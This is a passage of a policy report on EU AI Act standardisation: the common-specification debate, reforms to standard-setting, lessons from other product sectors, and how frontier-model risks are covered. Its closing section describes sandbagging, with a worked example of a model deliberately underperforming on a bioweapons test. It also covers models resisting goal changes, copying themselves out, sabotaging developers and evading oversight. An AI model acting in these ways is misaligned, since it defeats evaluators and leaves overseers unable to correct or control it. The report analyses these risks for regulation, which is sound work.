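The provider also needs enough data to support its claims. Suppose it decides that the tool may wrongly reject at most 15 per cent of qualified applicants with disabilities. It tests the tool on 100 such people, and the tool wrongly rejects 12. That rate is below the limit, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 20 per cent. If the tool wrongly rejected 192 out of 1,600, the rate would still be 12 per cent, but the plausible range would narrow to between 10 and 14 per cent, all of it below the limit. A small company may struggle to find 1,600 qualified people who are willing to disclose a disability. In that case, it should record the uncertainty, explain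 what it did to compensate, and keep measuring after the tool is on sale.

An authority will also ask why the limit was 15 per cent and not 5, so the provider should keep a record of the alternatives and their costs. A laboratory that repeats the tests can add credibility, though its report gives no presumption of conformity either. When the Commission cites a standard, the provider can compare the file with it and fill any gaps. This will be easier if the provider has organised the evidence by article from the start.

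### The argument over common specifications

Much of this argument was over separate proposals in a package called Omnibus IV. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 21 May 2025 with a companion directive, would let the Commission adopt common specifications under more product laws. Kommerskollegium counted ten sectoral laws that already allowed them and sixteen more that would do so under the Commission's plans. The proposals do not amend the AI Act, but they cover products that may contain high-risk AI, such as lifts and radio equipment.

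The arguments for common specifications are speed and democratic control. The Commission can act when a committee is stuck, and member states vote on the result. Anyone can read the resulting implementing act for free in the Official Journal. These are strong advantages when a rule involves a value judgement, such as how many honest students an exam tool may accuse of cheating. BusinessEurope, a business federation on the other side of the debate, makes a similar argument. According to Ashton's briefing for members of the European Parliament, *European product act*, the federation wants the Commission to check draft laws and standardisation requests early, partly so that political issues are not passed to standards committees.

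Democratic control is weaker over common specifications than over ordinary legislation, because Parliament cannot vote on them. National officials do vote on them, but this does not guarantee that anyone affected had a say in the text. Kommerskollegium found it unclear who would take part in drafting and whether the work would be as open as standardisation.

Industry groups mainly object to the loss of expertise. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, published a joint statement that accepts common specifications only as a fallback under strict criteria and opposes any "parallel system". FEM, a federation of materials handling manufacturers, co-signed a similar joint statement, which warns against duplicating the expertise in existing standards bodies and blames delays mainly on slow citation and the system of outside consultants who assess standards.

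The expertise argument applies well to AI. About a dozen officials could review JTC 21's drafts, but writing tests for accuracy and robustness takes more people and different experience. The Commission couldn't simply copy the unfinished drafts into law, because CEN and CENELEC hold the exploitation rights. The argument about slow citation does not apply well to AI, because most of the delay to the AI standards has come during drafting.

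World Trade Organization rules create another difficulty because they require countries to base technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. A specification written by the Commission could also make it harder for companies to use one product design in several markets. For AI, though, these problems come partly from the Act itself, since JTC 21 has also had to depart from ISO/IEC 42001.

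Copyright may be harder to solve. If the Commission puts ISO or IEC text into common specifications, everyone can read it for free, and the two bodies may object or demand compensation. If it leaves the text out, it has to write a substitute and may move further from international practice. When Kommerskollegium wrote its brief in 2025, the Commission had received no ISO- or IEC-based harmonised standards for citation since March 2024, when the Court ruled on free access. The dispute therefore gives the Commission a reason to use common specifications but also makes them difficult to write.

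Parliament and the Council reached a deal on Omnibus IV on 9 June 2026, and member states' ambassadors confirmed it on 26 June. The agreed text, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), keeps the ordinary route close to Article 41. The Commission must first request a standard and can act itself if that fails. A second, last-resort route requires no prior request, but the Commission may use it only if a lack of cooperation by international standards bodies prevents the European ones from adopting relevant international standards, and no alternative measure has solved the problem.

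The last-resort route has several safeguards. The Commission has to justify its use in a report and request a harmonised standard within six months of acting. It cannot go ahead if the member states' committee fails to reach an opinion, and the route expires after 48 months. Under the preamble, the Commission should also publish information about outside parties it hires to help with drafting. The public would then know more about who influenced a text than it can learn from what JTC 21 currently discloses.

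The Omnibus IV preamble also calls compliance with common specifications "purely voluntary", whereas Article 41 requires AI providers to justify any departure from them. A manufacturer of a lift with an AI safety component could eventually be subject to both rules for the same product.

### The proposed Regulation on European Standardisation

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012. It would change standard-setting in every sector, and the Commission expects it to save €300 million a year (Bonini, 2026, *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento*). The main changes are listed below as described in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) and *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΕΛΛΑΚ.

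| Subject | Proposed change | Possible effect on AI standards |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests | Less confusion than over the August 2025 date |
| Common specifications | Clearer rules for their use as a fallback | A more predictable alternative to a late standard |
| Interim documents | Companies could use some to support conformity before the full standard is ready | A first test method for accuracy could have legal value sooner |
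| Other organisations | The Commission could send requests to bodies beyond CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | Specialist groups could write particular texts |
| Transparency | Standards bodies would publish a list of stakeholders who took part in each standard | Outsiders could check the balance of interests in JTC 21 |
| Participation | Stronger duties to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities | More pressure on national mirror committees |
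| Access | Free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories | No need to request each text from the Commission |

The Commission estimates that these measures would cut the average development time from six years to four. That would still have been too slow for the original AI timetable. The Commission circulated its first draft request in December 2022, so standards developed in four years would be arriving now, 20 months after the first deadline.

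Interim documents look like the most useful change for AI. JTC 21 could publish a method for measuring robustness, let companies use it for a year or two, and correct it in the full standard. A weak interim text could give companies legal protection before anyone has properly tested it, but an early expiry date would limit the damage.

Opening the system to other organisations is riskier. Many organisations that write software standards admit companies directly, as ETSI does. These organisations may work faster and have better engineers, but the Commission would need strict conditions on membership and voting to limit the kind of outside influence that worried it at ETSI.

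The list of participants could settle the dispute over who sits on JTC 21. A regulation would make disclosure compulsory, which the European Ombudsman's suggestions in November did not. The list's value will depend on whether it names the experts' employers as well as the national bodies that appointed them.

In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three small-business groups, SBS, SMEunited and the builders' confederation EBC, welcome the idea of citing Technical Specifications, which are less formal than full standards, because small companies could get the presumption of conformity sooner. They fear that common specifications and newly designated organisations will fragment the system unless the Commission uses them strictly as a last resort. They also want free access to standards, but not if it is paid for by cutting support for small-business experts. SBS depends on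 such support and so has an interest, but the concern is fair. The three groups repeated their call for stronger representation in Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published on 3 December.

Before the proposal appeared, CEN-CENELEC's *European Product Act*, which reports on consultations from January 2026, asked the EU to keep its partnership with the standards bodies, treat harmonised standards as the preferred tool and make citation procedures stable. Orgalim, which represents technology industries, wanted the Commission to go further on speed, with binding limits of 9 to 12 months. For subjects as unsettled as bias in AI, a limit that short would probably produce vague texts or more missed deadlines.

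ANEC, which represents consumers, also gave its views in advance. It warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or quality, and wanted the Commission to keep final responsibility for whether standards respect fundamental rights. In its own summary, ANEC asks for a permanent assessment unit to replace the outside consultants, and says the harmonised standards system needs strengthening "rather than overhaul". Ashton seems to have misunderstood this, writing that ANEC wants to replace the system with a permanent mechanism inside the Commission.

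Open-source groups are the most enthusiastic, because their communities often work outside the three recognised standards bodies. Adach, for OpenForum Europe, welcomed the proposal as a step in the right direction. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ agreed but noted that the proposal's procedure for common specifications differs from the one in Omnibus IV. Lawmakers should align the two procedures before adoption, or manufacturers will have to learn different fallback rules for different products.

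Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. Omnibus IV took almost 13 months from proposal to political deal. At that pace, they would reach a deal on the new regulation in late October 2027, about five weeks before the Annex III duties begin, and would still have to adopt it formally. If the Commission replaces its current AI request when it expires in February 2027, the new request will almost certainly fall under the old rules.

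## What earlier product sectors show

CEN and CENELEC wrote harmonised standards for many other products before they started on AI. Their record helps to separate the problems that any harmonised standard can have from those specific to AI. The table covers four product laws that use harmonised standards and one, on cigarettes, that does not. For cigarettes, EU lawmakers instead named existing ISO methods in a directive, but the case shows what can happen when an industry helps to write the test for its own products.

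| Case | Order | Authors | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction products | More than 30 mandates (the old name for standardisation requests), dating from the 1990s | Mainly CEN | One standard cited between 2020 and mid-2023 |
| Medical devices | More than 200 standards, requested in April 2021 | CEN and CENELEC, often adopting ISO and IEC texts | First citations in July 2021, two months after the law began to apply |
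| Radio equipment cybersecurity | Standards for three duties, requested in August 2022 | A joint CEN and CENELEC committee on cybersecurity | 30 months from request to citation |
| Cigarette emissions | None: EU directives named existing ISO methods | ISO's tobacco committee, with industry participation | Not applicable |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Over 30 standards, requested in February 2025 | CEN, CENELEC and ETSI | 21 months to the first publication |

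### How long a harmonised standard takes

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) reports that harmonised standards take an average of six years from preparing the request to citation, which it calls "much too slow". The Council of the European Union's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025) gives figures on how that time is spent and what has changed since the Regulation took effect in January 2013.

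| Stage | Before the Regulation | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the request | 0.8 to 1 year | 1.7 years |
| Standards bodies accept it | 0.4 years | 0.1 years |
| Drafting | 2.9 to 5 years | 3.1 years |
| Standards bodies submit the finished text | 5.4 years | 0.3 years |
| Commission cites it | Not available | 0.9 years |
| Total | 9.5 to 11.8 years | 6.1 years |

The improvement comes mainly from the standards bodies, which now send finished texts to the Commission within months. The Commission takes longer than before to adopt a request. The AI quality management standard, EN 18286, took just under three and a half years from the adopted request to citation, compared with an average of 4.4 years for the same stages.

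CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* attributes much of the remaining time to the extra checks for harmonised standards. A European standard that supports no law takes 2.6 years to draft, while a harmonised one takes 3.1. For texts based on ISO or IEC work, the figures are 2.7 and 4.4 years. Some of the gap probably exists because a text that has to match a law takes more care to write, even without checks from outside the committee.

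When a standard has to support EU law, adopting an ISO or IEC text takes about 16 months longer than writing a European one, which is surprising because adoption should save time. JTC 21's decision to write its own quality management standard may therefore have caused less delay than it seemed to.

In its evaluation, the Commission attributes the delays to procedural hurdles, recurring quality problems in drafts, the controls it added after court rulings, a growing number of laws that need standards, and poor communication. The work also depends heavily on experts whom neither the Commission nor the standards bodies employ. According to the Commission's web page *Standardisation*, the standards bodies estimate that industry spends more than €900 million a year for experts to take part in standardisation at national, European and international level. EU funding for standardisation is about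 €18 million a year. KAN, a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, reports that the Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market.

### Construction products: 140 rejections

The Commission became stricter after *James Elliott*, the 2016 ruling that a cited standard forms part of EU law. It already had a backlog. In September 2017 its database listed 596 standards that the standards bodies had submitted but the Commission had not cited. In 2018 it took over managing the consultants who assess standards and told them to pay more attention to content. By December 2021 only seven of the older standards were still waiting for a decision.

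Clearing the backlog did not guarantee that the standards were cited. *The European Standardisation System at a Crossroads* (2023), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, reports that only 27.58 per cent of the consultants' assessments were positive, a figure taken from the European Commission's *Implementation of the Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 from 2016 to 2020* (2022). Consultants can assess the same standard more than once, so the share of standards eventually cited was probably higher. For ETSI, CERRE counted standards rather than assessments and found that the Commission had cited almost all of those started before 2015, but only a little over half of those started later.

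Industry groups blame the checks for delays. In *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe’s standardisation system* (2024), DIGITALEUROPE complains that the new procedures caused "significant delays and obstacles". CERRE argues that consultants may second-guess a whole working group and that they have an incentive to find faults to justify their jobs, but it had no access to individual cases to test this.

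In construction, many of the drafts seem to have been at fault too. In 2013 the EU replaced its construction directive with the Construction Products Regulation, which requires manufacturers to declare how their products perform, for example in a fire. But CEN's committees did not rewrite the standards to match, and the Commission did not update its mandates from the 1990s. At a webinar in June 2023, Commission officials said they had cited one construction standard since 2020 and rejected 140, according to the slides in CEN-CENELEC's *Harmonized standards under CPR* (2023). The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) explains that the drafts failed mostly for legal reasons, such as contradicting the Regulation or exceeding the mandate.

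When the Commission did not cite new standards, the consequences were worse in construction than they would be for AI, because construction law makes cited standards mandatory. If CEN improved a test for windows but the Commission did not cite the new edition, manufacturers still had to use the old test for their CE marking. Small Business Standards' *Construction products manufacturers and contractors urgently need a standardisation system that works* describes "acute confusion in the market" over standards that CEN had published but the Commission had not cited. Some member states added their own marks and approvals, which the Commission considers illegal. Some manufacturers used an alternative route to the CE marking, based on individual technical assessments, but the Commission warned that the extra work could paralyse that route as well.

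The repair has been slow. The Commission and the member states ranked 34 product families by eight criteria, including safety and national regulatory needs, and put precast concrete first. Just preparing the concrete request took more than three years, from late 2021 until CEN accepted it in 2025, along with requests for cement and structural metal products.

A new construction regulation, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission write technical specifications itself under certain conditions. The European Parliament's summary gives "persistent delays" in standardisation as the reason. Harmonised standards already in force on 8 January 2026 remain valid, according to the Croatian Ministry of Physical Planning, Construction and State Assets' *Deadlines, documents and other important information regarding Regulation (EU) 2024/3110*. This avoids a gap but keeps old texts in use. The Commission's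 web page on the previous regulation refers manufacturers to lists of standards from March 2018 and March 2019.

### Medical devices: a new law with no cited standards

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) began to apply on 26 May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. At that point, the Commission had not cited any standards under it. It cited the first five in July, most of them about sterilisation. Under the old device directives, manufacturers could rely on more than 200 cited standards, but these gave no presumption of conformity with the new Regulation.

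Most of the delay came before drafting began. Lawmakers adopted the Regulation in April 2017, but CEN and CENELEC refused the Commission's first request in 2020 and accepted a second only in spring 2021. The Commission could cite a few standards quickly because they already existed and needed little or no change.

Manufacturers coped by continuing to use international standards, especially ISO 13485 on quality management and ISO 14971 on risk management. These gave no presumption of conformity at first, but they were good evidence of the state of the art. Official guidance from April 2021 confirmed that manufacturers could use standards the Commission had not cited. Notified bodies, which examine all but the lowest-risk devices, knew these standards well and could check the evidence against the Regulation. The Commission cited European versions of both standards in 2022. *Navigating the EU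 AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) lists them among the most relevant for device manufacturing.

The Commission also wrote some rules itself. In July 2022 it adopted common specifications for high-risk laboratory tests, such as those for HIV and hepatitis. They set minimum numbers of samples and performance levels, detail that general AI standards rarely contain. Numerical limits are easier to agree on for an HIV test because it has one purpose and laboratories can establish whether a blood sample contains the virus.

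Notified bodies' lack of capacity was a bigger problem for the medical device sector than standards were. They could not reassess all existing devices in time, so in March 2023 lawmakers gave manufacturers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet the new rules, depending on the device's risk. The copyright dispute with ISO and IEC could make standards a bigger problem again, because so many device standards are international texts.

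Medical device makers that use AI will have to comply with both the AI Act and device law. Zanon Diaz and colleagues studied AI that inspects high-risk devices, such as stents and pacemakers, in the factory. They found that the two laws' duties differ in "scope and depth", for example on risk management, training data and monitoring. The relationship between the two laws may also change. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025) accompanies a proposal that would simplify the device rules and amend the AI Act's list of product laws.

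### Radio equipment: citation with exceptions

In October 2021 the Commission decided that internet-connected radio equipment, such as phones, baby monitors and smartwatches, must protect networks, personal data and users' money. These requirements were to apply from 1 August 2024, but the Commission postponed them by a year because the standards were running late. CEN and CENELEC published the three-part standard, EN 18031, in August 2024.

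The Commission cited all three parts on 28 January 2025, in Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138, but with restrictions:

- If a device lets its user go without a password, following the password clauses gives no presumption of conformity. This applies to all three parts.
- For toys and childcare equipment, some of the access controls in part 2 give no presumption unless parents or guardians can control access.
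- For equipment that handles money, the methods for secure updates in part 3 are not enough to give the presumption.

A restriction can be expensive for a manufacturer. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, companies can assess their own compliance with these duties only if they apply cited standards in full. A company selling a connected doll without suitable parental controls therefore needed a notified body, while the maker of an ordinary smartwatch with a password could assess its own compliance.

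This case is the closest precedent for the AI standards because the subject was new, the standards were late and the Commission postponed the duties. It turned out fairly well, since the faults the Commission found were specific and most manufacturers could still use most of the text. But manufacturers had only six months between the citation of the standards and the start of the duties, about as long as providers of recruitment tools could have with the AI risk management standard.

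The restrictions also show how much can depend on a single clause. The Commission decided that a manufacturer should not be able to rely on the standard if it lets users choose whether to set a password, although a committee could reasonably argue that users should have that choice. A similar dispute over AI might concern a clause that lets a provider skip a bias test if the customer agrees.

### Cigarettes: a precise test that misses real use

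The EU's Tobacco Products Directive (2014/40) limits the smoke from a cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. It requires laboratories to measure these amounts with named ISO methods, which an earlier directive also used. Under these methods, a machine takes puffs of a fixed size at fixed intervals, and the laboratory analyses the smoke.

Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of them. A cigarette can therefore pass the test and still give a smoker more than 10 milligrams of tar. Another method, Canadian Intense, produces much higher readings because it closes the holes and uses larger, more frequent puffs.

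In 2018, Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that works to prevent youth smoking, and other organisations asked the Dutch product safety authority to act against filter cigarettes that exceeded the limits in real use. The authority refused, and a court in Rotterdam referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. The foundation argued, among other things, that the tobacco industry had been involved in writing the ISO methods.

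On 22 February 2022, in case C-160/20, the Court held that industry participation did not by itself invalidate the Directive's rule on measurement. It also held that the ISO methods could not bind the general public, because the EU had not published them in the Official Journal, although they could bind companies with access to them. The Court left the Rotterdam judges to decide what this meant for the cigarettes on sale. They sided with the foundation in November 2022, and the case went to appeal.

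The legal route was quite different from the one for AI. The Commission had not requested the ISO methods or assessed them against a checklist. They gave no presumption of conformity because the Directive made them compulsory. AI standards have more safeguards, and a provider can choose another method.

The technical lesson is still relevant, because whoever designs the test helps decide how strict the legal limit is. Laboratories could repeat the cigarette test and get similar results, so it would probably have met the Commission's requirement that tests be reproducible, but it did not measure what smokers inhale. The trade union confederation ETUC complains more generally that industry shapes harmonised standards to reflect "prevailing market priorities". Tobacco is an extreme example, since manufacturers had an obvious interest in low readings.

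### The Cyber Resilience Act: ordered after the law was final

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost all connected products and software, from door locks and routers to password managers. It entered into force in December 2024, and the Commission ordered the standards less than two months later.

The first standard came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. It contains general principles for managing cybersecurity throughout a product's life. The deadline in the request was the end of August, so the standard was about eleven weeks late.

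The first AI standard took 38 months from the original request to publication, and the cybersecurity standard took 21. The comparison favours cybersecurity because its drafters could build on EN 18031 and decades of practice, and because general principles are easier to write than specific tests. Over 30 standards are in preparation, and the harder work is still to come. Some are not due until the end of October 2027, six weeks before the Act, as adopted, applies in full.

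For cybersecurity, the Commission ordered general standards as well as specific ones for products such as browsers and routers. For AI, it allowed specific rules but did not require them, so a company selling recruitment software cannot count on a standard about recruitment.

### What carries over to AI

Standards are likely to fail if the Commission's request no longer matches the law. The construction committees worked from mandates that were decades old, while the AI drafters spent two years working from a request based on the proposed Act. The Commission corrected the AI request much sooner, but making the request early did not lead to early standards. The Cyber Resilience Act suggests that the Commission can wait until a law is final and still get its first standard faster. One publication is thin evidence, but the explanation is plausible because drafters who know the final wording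 have less to redo.

Early checks also seem to help. Construction committees often learned of a legal fault only when the Commission rejected a finished standard. For AI, officials comment on drafts as the experts write them, and the Commission cited EN 18286 about 11 weeks after publication, against an average of 0.9 years in 2024. But CERRE's criticism also applies here, because someone who attends throughout can end up with "a voice – if not a veto". EN 18286 covers company procedures, so a standard on bias or accuracy will be a better test of whether early checks prevent rejections.

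The cigarette case is a warning for JTC 21 when it designs tests. A recruitment tool might perform well on neatly formatted CVs written by native speakers and much worse on the CVs that employers actually receive. Repeating the test would give the same good result. A standard could require the provider to show that the test data resemble the data expected in the intended use, and to compare the test results with the tool's performance after sale. Experts who do not work for AI providers should help choose the test conditions, since these can matter as much as the pass mark.

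Construction also shows the danger of standards that nobody can update. The Commission found in its 2025 evaluation that most of the cited standards in all sectors were more than five years old. That age may be acceptable for a test of concrete, but a robustness test for AI could be obsolete much sooner. Unlike construction firms, AI providers are allowed to switch to a better method, but the presumption of conformity gives them a reason to keep using an outdated test.

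It is better to correct faults before citation than afterwards. The Commission's evaluation describes the formal objection procedure as "too long, cumbersome and inefficient". The radio equipment restrictions took effect with the citation, so manufacturers knew about them before relying on the standard.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers in established sectors often agree on what counts as a defect, which makes testing much simpler. Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe a formula that device makers use to decide how many items to test:

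n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

Suppose a manufacturer wants 95 per cent confidence that an inspection system catches at least 99 per cent of cracked parts. The manufacturer must test it on 299 cracked parts, and the system must catch every one. A system that caught only 99 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the factory has too few cracked parts, engineers can make more.

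Part of this method works for detecting discrimination. A tester could submit 299 CVs twice, changing only the applicant's name from male-sounding to female-sounding. If no decision changed, the tester could be 95 per cent confident that this swap changes the decision for fewer than one in 100 similar CVs. JTC 21 could standardise such a test now.

The test would not show whether the tool's criteria were fair. A tool that rejects everyone with a career break would pass, even though it might exclude many more women than men. To count these rejections as defects, someone has to decide whether the employer has a good enough reason for the rule. With a cracked part, engineers can decide what counts as a defect before the test begins.

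Product standards have dealt with rights before. Part 2 of EN 18031 covers personal data and privacy, and the Commission's restriction on toys was meant to protect children. But Part 2 mainly specifies technical protections, such as access controls and encryption, and an assessor can check whether a device has them. Writing it did not require deciding how much unequal treatment is acceptable. Logging and cybersecurity for AI involve similar work, so experience from other sectors should transfer well to them, but it will transfer less well to bias and the acceptable level of risk.

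This contrast is less sharp than it seems, because regulators have long had to make decisions about physical products without good accident data. In its 2022 assessment of construction law, the European Commission said that data on safety incidents were missing and that numerical evidence of harm was scarce.

Construction has a useful division of labour that the AI Act lacks. Harmonised standards describe how to measure a product's performance, and member states decide what level their buildings need. CEN can specify a fire test without deciding how fire-resistant a school must be. Under the AI Act, the provider usually chooses the level when applying the standard's method. Public authorities could adopt part of the construction model when they buy AI. An education ministry could use JTC 21's method to measure false accusations by exam software, and state in its purchasing terms how many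 it will accept.

Many AI providers also can't rely on notified bodies the way device makers did when they had no cited standards. A notified body could judge whether a device maker's evidence was good enough. Providers of recruitment and exam tools assess themselves, so they may learn that an authority disagrees only after they have sold the product. AI medical devices are in a better position because many already go to a notified body.

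Lawmakers have departed from the usual system where it did not suit the subject. For company sustainability reports, which also involve social questions, they set up a separate body to develop standards. For health data, they chose to rely mainly on specifications adopted by the European Commission. The Commission's evaluation cites both as justified exceptions. Either approach could work for the parts of AI standards that depend most on value judgements, while CEN and CENELEC continued to write the technical tests.

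## Whether the risks of frontier models are covered

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes frontier models as "the most advanced AI models available or under development". The AI Act has no such category. Its closest equivalent is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A model normally falls into this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations or the Commission designates it. A risk is systemic if it comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on them.

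The harmonised standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems, so for now providers of frontier models can use the Code of Practice instead.

### Two routes through the Act

Four provisions connect general-purpose models to standards:

- Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40*, paragraph 1, a cited standard can give the presumption of conformity to general-purpose models too.
- Article 40(2) of the EU AI Act (2024) tells the Commission to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay", including, "as applicable", for general-purpose models.
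- Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice for the duties that apply to general-purpose models in general, such as technical documentation, until a harmonised standard is published.
- Article 55(2) does the same for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists these as model evaluations, assessing and reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity.

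A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. The Commission seems to want one eventually, but Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that it wanted to test the Code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. There is no sign of a change since then. CEN and CENELEC (2026), in their summary of the Commission's 2026 standardisation programme, listed AI first among its five priorities but did not mention general-purpose models.

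Even 2030 now looks optimistic. If the Commission began preparing a request today and the work took about six years, which is the average, it would cite the standard around the end of 2032. If it adopted a request in January 2027 and the standards bodies worked as fast as they did on EN 18286, it would cite the standard in mid-2030.

Critics could argue that the Commission has already breached its duty to act without undue delay, but the words "as applicable" give it a reasonable defence. Until the Commission requests a standard, it cannot adopt common specifications.

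The Act's duties on these models are already enforceable. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Providers cannot rely on a presumption of conformity to answer such questions.

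### How the Code's safety chapter works

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, contains ten commitments. For a new model, a company that has signed the chapter goes through roughly these steps:

1. It writes a framework explaining how it manages systemic risk, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
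2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model, works out how each harm could happen, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it has set itself, adding a safety margin for uncertainty.
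5. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model, and repeats the assessment.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release.

Under the Code, the company decides what risk is acceptable, as it does under JTC 21's risk management draft, but the Code limits that choice more tightly. Its risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The company can skip this testing if the model is no riskier than an earlier one that qualifies as a safe reference, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

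According to the Code's own objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The AI Office could still find that a signatory's testing fell short of the Act's requirements.

### Five risks compared

The table compares how four sets of documents deal with five risks. "Addressed" means a text names the risk and sets a duty to deal with it. "Touched on" means a more general provision covers part of the risk.

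| Risk | Commission's 2025 request | JTC 21 drafts | Code's safety chapter | ISO/IEC and ETSI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Touched on: human oversight (Annex II, 2.5) | Touched on: human oversight (prEN 18229) | Addressed: one of the four named risks (Appendix 1.4) | Touched on: ISO/IEC 22989 grades levels of automation |
| Deception of evaluators | Absent: general wording on testing only (Annex II, 1) | Absent from published scopes | Addressed: tests must minimise deception (Appendix 3.2) | Absent |
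| Dangerous cyber and biological capability | Absent: cybersecurity means protecting the system (Annex II, 2.8) | Absent: prEN 18282 has the same focus | Addressed: two of the four named risks (Appendix 1.4) | Touched on for cyber: ETSI standards protect possible targets |
| Misbehaviour of autonomous agents | Touched on: systems that keep learning after sale (Annex II, 1) | Touched on: autonomy (prEN 18228) and running code (prEN 18282) | Touched on: sources of risk (Appendix 1.3) and optional safeguards (Measure 5.1) | Touched on: the same automation scale |
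| Internal use before release | Absent: high-risk systems only | Absent | Touched on: Measures 1.2, 4.2 and 7.1, and Appendix 4.4 | Absent |

Some of these entries are less certain than others. Most of JTC 21's drafts are confidential, so the third column relies mainly on their published scopes and on descriptions by people who follow the work. In July 2026, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had 44 published standards and 48 in development, according to Portail Qualité. Some of the unfinished ones may deal with these risks.

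Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system. A stop button works for a recruitment tool, but it would not help much against a model that had copied itself to other computers.

Experts also disagree about how realistic the risk is. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard for AI, has a scale of automation. *AI Agents Under EU Law*, whose authors include Smith and James Gealy of SaferAI, describes a system that can change its own goals without outside control as "the domain of science fiction". The Code treats resistance to changes in a model's goals as a possible source of risk. The paper also warns that training by reward could lead agents to evade human oversight, so the two positions partly overlap. Still, a committee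 that works by consensus would struggle to write requirements for a danger that some members considered imaginary.

A model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a provider considers a model dangerous if it correctly answers more than 50 of 100 questions on making biological weapons. A model that could answer 60 detects the test and answers only 20 correctly. It would pass under a standard that set the questions and the limit but not how to check for sandbagging.

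Under the Code, the provider must try at least as hard as a realistic attacker could to bring out everything the model can do, for example by giving it tools or more computing time, or by training it further. Outsiders already use this rule to judge companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares it with the reported testing of models from eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

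The request covers attacks on an AI system but not attacks carried out with one. That is reasonable for a recruitment tool, which needs protection from tampering but is unlikely to be used to attack other systems. For frontier models, attacks carried out with the model are at least as important a danger, and the Commission wrote in its action plan that frontier AI was "marking a shift in cybersecurity". ETSI is writing 17 standards under the Cyber Resilience Act for products such as browsers, firewalls and routers. These could make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't limit a model's capabilities or address biological weapons.

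An **autonomous agent** is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as writing and running code, with little human involvement. Its risks can fall outside both JTC 21's standards, which cover whole systems but only high-risk ones, and the Code, which covers models but only systemic risks. If a coding agent deleted a small company's customer records, the agent would probably not be a high-risk system, and the harm would be much too small to be systemic.

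*AI Agents Under EU Law* finds that the draft standards only partly address the problems of agents. It quotes The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, which concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

A laboratory may use a new model internally for months to write code or do research before releasing it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so a laboratory could argue that the Act does not yet apply.

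The Code goes further by having companies that sign it promise to assess risk throughout a model's development, and to continue developing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. They must also guard against a model copying itself out of the company or sabotaging the company's work. But the full assessment and the report to the AI Office are not due until release. If a company started using a model in January and released it in June, it could run only lighter tests in between, and the AI Office might not receive a report for five months. The report would have to describe how the company had used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

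### Who brings expertise in frontier safety

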